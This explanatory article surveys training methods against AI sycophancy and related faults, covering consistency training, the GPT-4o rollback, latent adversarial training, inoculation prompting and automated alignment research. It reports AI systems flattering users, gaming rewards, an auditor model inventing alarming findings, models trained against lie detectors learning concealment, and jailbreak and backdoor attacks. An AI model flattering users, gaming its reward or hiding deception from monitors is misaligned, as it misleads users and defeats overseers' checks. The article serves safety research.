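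The count of mentions was also generous, because it included any text that would make no sense without the cue, even if the reference was indirect. A reader who didn't know which cue to look for would miss some of these mentions.

RMCT needs few questions but a lot of computation. The researchers trained it on 64 questions with 128 samples for each of two prompts, or 16,384 replies. BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to clearly reduce switching, and its main run used 2,048 plus an equal number of ordinary instructions. RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates on several related prompts towards their average. That would suit messages where the user's opinion runs throughout and can't just be deleted, but the experiments didn't test it.

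A program can read the chosen option from a multiple-choice answer, so T was easy to compute here. For flattery or tact, T would have to come from a trained judge, and the model could learn the judge's mistakes.

### Reinforcing faults that are already there

BCT can also entrench faults because it uses the model's own replies as labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) describe the experiment on 108 deliberately faulty models mentioned earlier. They made some of the models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. Every label was correct, but the models learned to agree with the user. When a user later suggested that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8 (it is 6), they tended to confirm that too.

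The researchers then applied several kinds of consistency training. The table gives the average change in the rate of faulty behaviour for BCT and for ACT, the penalty on activations, over 20 runs each:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a reward | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Relying on a spurious topic in restaurant reviews | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
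| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 ACT runs. It fell in seven of the 20 BCT runs, but that difference from an even split could be chance.

Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models that usually gave sound replies to clean prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic ones. This explanation is plausible, but in the example that Africa and Mani print, the clean prompt just asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no answer to agree with. The sycophantic habit would therefore have to affect replies to plain questions too.

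They also suggest that sycophancy is hard to remove because it is so uniform. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the attempts to exploit a reward varied widely. Methods that choose or revise the model's own replies increased sycophancy. Choosing the reply the model was most confident in raised it by 4.2 points, and asking the model to improve its own draft raised it by 7.8, whereas training on one unselected reply per prompt lowered it by 0.7.

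Consistency training may be less likely to make an ordinary chat assistant sycophantic. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions without instruction tuning and changed it by −0.2 points in versions with it. Africa and Mani still advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards. The training can also change other behaviour. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs.

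### Users' ratings and GPT-4o

An added reward can cause problems even when it measures something useful. The withdrawn GPT-4o update included a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

An added reward can let a model satisfy the training signal without meeting the criterion, even if the existing rewards stay the same. In an invented example, the main reward gives a candid reply about a weak poem 0.6 and a flattering one 0.2, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.54 to 0.34. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although the main reward still favours the candid one by the same amount.

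OpenAI then tested the update partly with the same kind of feedback. In its trials with small groups of users, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on those ratings whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI says the trials lacked the right signals to reveal the problem.

The ratings also came too soon. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might click thumbs-up on a response that enthusiastically supports an impulsive decision, then regret the decision a month later, but the rating would stay positive.

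How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI found that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This first repair used neither new data nor a new loss. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

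Anthropic researchers Rosu and Wang (2026) report a more blatant version of the problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They tried one reward for how concerning the findings were and another that gave a pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

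It helped to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each alone, and to make half of each training batch models with nothing to find. These harmless models were needed to keep false alarms rare, much as a sycophancy data set needs examples in which the user is right. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Those figures come from the researchers' own evaluation, although the auditor also did well on a separate set of models whose faults came from fine-tuning.

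### Should interpretability tools be part of training?

*Interpretability* tools, such as probes, are meant to show what a network is computing, so they could in principle reveal a fault that the model's replies don't. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model against an internal detector of deception can produce either honesty or concealment, depending on the setup.

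Critics of using these tools in training want to save them for testing. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector stops flagging it, passing that detector is poor evidence that the model is honest. A milder form of this problem occurred when the penalty on image classifiers drove its own explanation measure to zero while other measures still highlighted the shortcut. Losing a lie detector would matter much more, because a developer can look up the right answer for a misclassified digit but may have no other way to check for a hidden motive.

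Supporters of training on a model's internals reply that every training signal is a proxy that a model can learn to satisfy without meeting the real goal. Developers already train on a model's visible behaviour and then judge the model by its behaviour, and to supporters it isn't obvious why internals should be treated differently. Some supporters also doubt that this training would ruin a useful lie detector, because they don't trust any that exist yet. These are fair points, but they are better reasons to run experiments than to train a powerful model this way.

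Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the most ambitious case for the tools. It objects that developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what the model learns from each example. For instance, training a model on many texts that solve arithmetic problems in pirate speech improves its arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each update into recognisable parts, then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech.

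According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the model still has to produce pirate speech to fit the examples, so it learns another way to do so. The company's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", meaning that an intervention shouldn't oppose what the model must learn to fit the data. Goodfire followed this principle in its work on hallucinations by running the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change the replies but not how the copy processed them. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model too.

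That result is encouraging for factual errors, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has a financial interest in the result. It also doesn't establish whether the same is true for deception or sycophancy. When Fel and colleagues trained directly through a probe's score, that probe stopped working, although a newly fitted one still worked. Some researchers who support this line of work worry most about repeatedly refitting a probe during training, which they expect to do more lasting damage to other tools.

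A more conditional defence, published in 2026, starts from the human brain. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend, so the brain's reward seems to respond to an internal belief, much like a reward based on a probe. Yet people don't generally stop knowing their friends are in trouble just to avoid the distress.

The proposed explanation is that the brain learns beliefs and desires in different ways. Rewards change what a person wants, while correct and mistaken predictions change what the person believes, so the reward doesn't directly distort the beliefs it depends on. Current language models have no such division, so the critics' objection holds for them even on this account. The defence is therefore a case for research on systems that do have one, with the caveat that indirect distortions might still defeat the idea. Goodfire's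 frozen copy provides a limited version of the same separation, because the probe reads a network that training can't change.

The simplest compromise is to keep some tools for validation and never train on them. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training, where they have to run constantly, and slower, more thorough ones for a final test. Papadatos and Freedman similarly selected replies with a probe and measured sycophancy with GPT-4. However, many interpretability tools rest on the same assumptions about how networks store information, so a change that makes one tool's results inaccurate may do the same to another's. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and calls its solutions hypothetical until someone has tested them extensively.

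Keeping a tool out of the loss may not be enough to keep it independent either. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, in November 2026. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve safety. This isn't the same as training on a probe, but if researchers keep changing a training run until Goodfire's tools detect no problem, they will gradually select for models in which those tools detect no problem.

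Chains of thought raise the same issue, because developers read them to check on models and could also reward models for what they contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement-learning run. As The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. This prevents graders from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look good.

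OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that protecting the reasoning will become harder. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

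The guideline on graders applies only to reinforcement learning. BCT has no grader. It uses ordinary fine-tuning on models' own replies, and this made the models stop mentioning cues. A developer could therefore follow the guideline exactly and still train a model to stop mentioning them.

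## Does mixing the two approaches help?

Mixing the two approaches can help, but simply adding one method's loss to another's may not. Training with ACT and BCT together, for example, did no better than BCT alone. Methods that build the difficulty into the objective have done better. In a 2026 experiment on sycophancy, a search that could change only the training data closed 4.5% of the gap to perfect performance, while one that could also change the objective closed 26.4%.

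### Attacking activations instead of writing prompts

An attacker that writes prompts has to try one wording after another. *Latent adversarial training* avoids this search by disturbing the activations directly. If h(x; θ) stands for the activations partway through the network and g for the rest of the network, training solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( g( h(xᵢ; θ) + δᵢ ; θ ), yᵢ ) ]

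The inner step finds the disturbance δᵢ, no larger than ε, that most raises the loss on the correct reply yᵢ. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the correct reply despite this disturbance.

Suppose a model has two possible replies to a question about a weak poem and gives the candid one a 95% probability. The loss is 0.05, so ordinary training has little to correct. If a disturbance cuts the probability to 27%, the loss rises to 1.31, and the gradient on the candid reply's logit lead grows from 0.05 to 0.73. The disturbance turns an easy prompt into a hard training example without anyone having to write a new one.

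In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a *targeted* version. In the inner step, they searched for the disturbance that makes a particular bad reply most likely, so each prompt needs a good reply and a bad one. They disturbed four layers spaced evenly through the network.

The main saving is in computation. On Llama-2 7B, an earlier method that searched for adversarial text during training took 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training. The latent method took nine times as much and did as well or better on all but one measure. On Llama-3 8B, the rates of successful attack were:

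| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled opening of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Searched-for suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Searched-for suffix after many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Compliance with harmless requests stayed at almost 100%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column also includes disturbances to the numbers that represent the input words, so the gain isn't all due to the deeper layers. The true attack success rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false positives.

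The method is most useful when nobody knows which input causes the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models with *backdoors*, hidden phrases that switch on harmful behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the phrase can't put it in a training example. For one backdoor, a reward model gave replies to prompts containing the phrase an average score of −10.1. Direct preference optimisation alone raised the average only to −4.3, but adding latent attacks raised it to 2.5. Direct preference optimisation alone also strengthened one of the other backdoors.

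The drawback is that nobody can read a disturbance, because it is a list of numbers. When contractors attacked Redwood's classifier, by contrast, people could look at each snippet, dispute its label and notice that many used the same trick. A disturbance also may not correspond to any text a user could write. The method is sensitive to the choice of data, layers and ε, and the researchers tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

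### Training on bad examples without acquiring the trait

Latent adversarial training pushes a model towards bad behaviour while training it on good replies. Two methods from 2025 also push the model towards bad behaviour, but train it on bad replies. These methods are useful when a developer wants to train a model on a data set that contains flattery and can't remove it all.

*Inoculation prompting* adds a request for the unwanted trait, such as an instruction to flatter the user, to the training prompts. *Preventative steering* leaves the prompts alone and adds a fixed vector to the activations in one layer:

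h′ = h + ε · v

Here v is the same kind of trait direction as in the reliance penalty, and ε is now the strength of the push. In both methods, the developer removes the added prompt or vector after training. Because the prompt or vector already supplies the flattery during training, the developer hopes that training will build less of it into the parameters.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. They fine-tuned it on replies with an "evil" persona, then had GPT-4.1-mini score its answers for that trait from 0 to 100.

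To compare inoculation prompting and steering fairly, the researchers used a harmless trait to match their strengths. They trained the model on a version of the data written entirely in capitals, which it should still learn to imitate. Without a defence, 99.4% of its output was in capitals. Drawing inoculation prompts at random from a set of three reduced this to 54.8%, and steering with ε at 2 reduced it to 50.8%, so they used those settings. Stronger settings blocked the evil persona almost completely but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

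| Training data | No defence | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Strongly evil | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting did about equally well on a model that started without the trait, but steering did much better on one that had already learned it. After further training on strongly evil data, steering left the score 61.0 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation prompting left it only 0.7 points lower. A single fixed inoculation prompt worked better than a set of three, but on a moderately evil model it still lowered the score by only 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering.

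Single prompts also reduced sycophancy more than the set of three did in training on sycophantic replies. The sycophancy score was 94.1 after undefended training, 41.1 with the set of three prompts, and 5.6 on average with single prompts.

### Do they work by the same mechanism?

Mixing the two approaches probably doesn't help, although neither mechanism is fully understood. The model may learn to associate the bad behaviour with an unusual cue that is missing after training, but this alone doesn't seem to explain both mechanisms. Random vectors and neutral prompts are unusual cues too, and they left at least 95% of the trait in place. Much of the remaining evil behaviour did disappear when the researchers changed the system prompt between training and testing, so association plays some part. A developer should therefore test a defended model with more than one system prompt.

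Grant and colleagues next measured whether training was pushing the activations towards the evil direction or away from it. They used the cosine between that direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations, so a positive value means that training strengthens the trait. The cosine was 0.0122 without a defence. Inoculation prompts reduced it nearly to zero (0.0023), and preventative steering made it negative (−0.0214), which means that training then pushed the activations away from the evil direction.

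To test whether the push matters, the researchers changed the gradient. A model trained on evil data scored 0.5 instead of 90.0 when they forced the gradient's evil component to point away from the trait, and a model trained on ordinary data scored 97.7 when they forced it towards the trait. But removing the component only partly weakened preventative steering, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, and made no difference to inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting must therefore work mainly in some other way.

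The training loss also changed in opposite directions. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on the evil replies from 3.70 to 3.36, as one would expect if the prompt made those replies less surprising. The steering vector raised it to 3.97. Since steering adds the same vector at every position, the chain rule connects this result to the gradient:

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨ ∂L/∂hₜ , v ⟩

The loss is lowest where the total push along v is zero, which happened at an ε of about 0.75. Above that value, the vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to fit the data, so training moves the model away from the trait. This would explain why a strong vector can remove a trait the model already has.

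The size of the gradient shift doesn't predict which defence will work better. On Llama-3.1 8B, inoculation prompting reduced the evil score to 0.9 and preventative steering only to 55.8, even though steering shifted the gradient more. On the original Qwen model, steering also reduced hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### What automated researchers chose

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents choose between changing the data and changing the objective. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours on each of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. Each method they proposed was used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

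Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% would score only 20%, so an agent couldn't win by improving results on the easy benchmarks alone. When the researchers instead scored one group on a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another.

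According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten faults. The best methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many noisy attempts. The trained models also got worse at following exact formatting instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability because its samples were too small to detect a drop of that size reliably.

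Some winning methods changed only the data, while others also changed the objective. The winning method on deception closed 82% of the gap using the ordinary language-model loss on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Many of the examples came in pairs that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

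The winner on sycophancy changed both. It used *self-distillation*, in which the model learns to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the *teacher*. The agents had steered the teacher's activations away from sycophancy. The loss measures the mismatch with the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ p · log( p / q )

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible next word and q is the model's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10%, while the model under pressure from the user gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.55. It reaches zero when the two agree. BCT trains on one recorded reply, whereas this loss also conveys how likely the alternatives were.

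The researchers then restricted what the agents could change and repeated the search on sycophancy:

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public data only, ordinary loss | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, ordinary loss | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Data and objective without these restrictions | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data here, but they call the result a case study. It covers one fault in a 2-billion-parameter model, with one run for each row, and they didn't test these methods on unseen benchmarks. The scoring rule also contributed to the low figures. With free data and the ordinary loss, the best method closed 37% of the gap on feedback about users' work but only about 1% on a benchmark of personal conflicts, and that weak result pulled down the whole score.

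I also doubt that the two approaches are as separate as the table's rows suggest. A steered teacher produces targets, much as a person correcting replies does, and the KL term lets the model learn more from each target. Most of the improvement came from adding a loss that could use this richer information.

In another experiment, changing only the data brought a model close to a much more heavily trained one. Claude Sonnet 5 could write training data, but not new losses, for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had optimised for that audit, so the comparison is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't measure.

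### Keeping the criterion adjustable

All these methods fix the criterion during training, which is awkward for a quality like tact, where users want different things. *Conditional pretraining* instead teaches a model to respond to settings that people can change after training. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to build Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in *Steerable by Design*.

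They first used another model's activations to label each short segment of training text with the features present in it, drawn from a list of 844. They also spliced documents together so that the preceding text was a less reliable guide to what came next. A separate part of the network reads the labels and passes them to the part that writes text, but the text can't change the labels. The objective adds a second task, predicting the features of the next segment, with a weight of 0.1:

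L = L(next word) + 0.1 · L(next features)

This second task lets the model choose its own settings when nobody supplies them.

Without a separate channel, a model has to infer from the text what kind of writing comes next. As a simplified example, suppose a slangy word has a probability of 20% in Reddit posts and 1% in Wikipedia articles. If the text so far makes Reddit 10% likely, the word's probability is 2.9%. If an attacker adds text that makes Reddit 90% likely, it rises to 18.1%. A model told through that channel to write like Wikipedia doesn't have to guess the source, so in this example the probability stays at 1%.

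For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size, on the same steered conversations they had used to fine-tune Mancelle-3B. One version took an instruction in the prompt and the other took a list of features. A judge scored how strongly a requested concept appeared in each reply, from 0 to 2. Without an attack, the Pythia version with instructions followed the requests more strongly than Mancelle-3B did. The attackers then added material to the prompt to suppress the concept while keeping the reply fluent:

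| Model and control | Score kept after a search for adversarial text | Concepts suppressed by a trained attacker | Score kept after an attack with optimised numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, list of features | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

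The gap was small for the text search and large for the stronger attacks. Pythia was pretrained on different text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A smaller experiment came closer to isolating it by training a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data. After the attacks, the conditional Mancelle model scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model's best result was 0.83.

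The protection applies only to attacks through the prompt. An attacker who could write directly into the network's internal values removed most of the steering. Castillo and colleagues report a modest drop in general ability. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the ordinarily fine-tuned Pythia. They attribute the drop to repeating their training text nearly ten times to reduce the labelling needed. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

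The labels are still a proxy for a subjective criterion. A developer can reduce flattery only if some combination of the 844 features identifies it. The researchers tested whether requested concepts appeared in replies, which is easier to judge than whether a reply was tactful.
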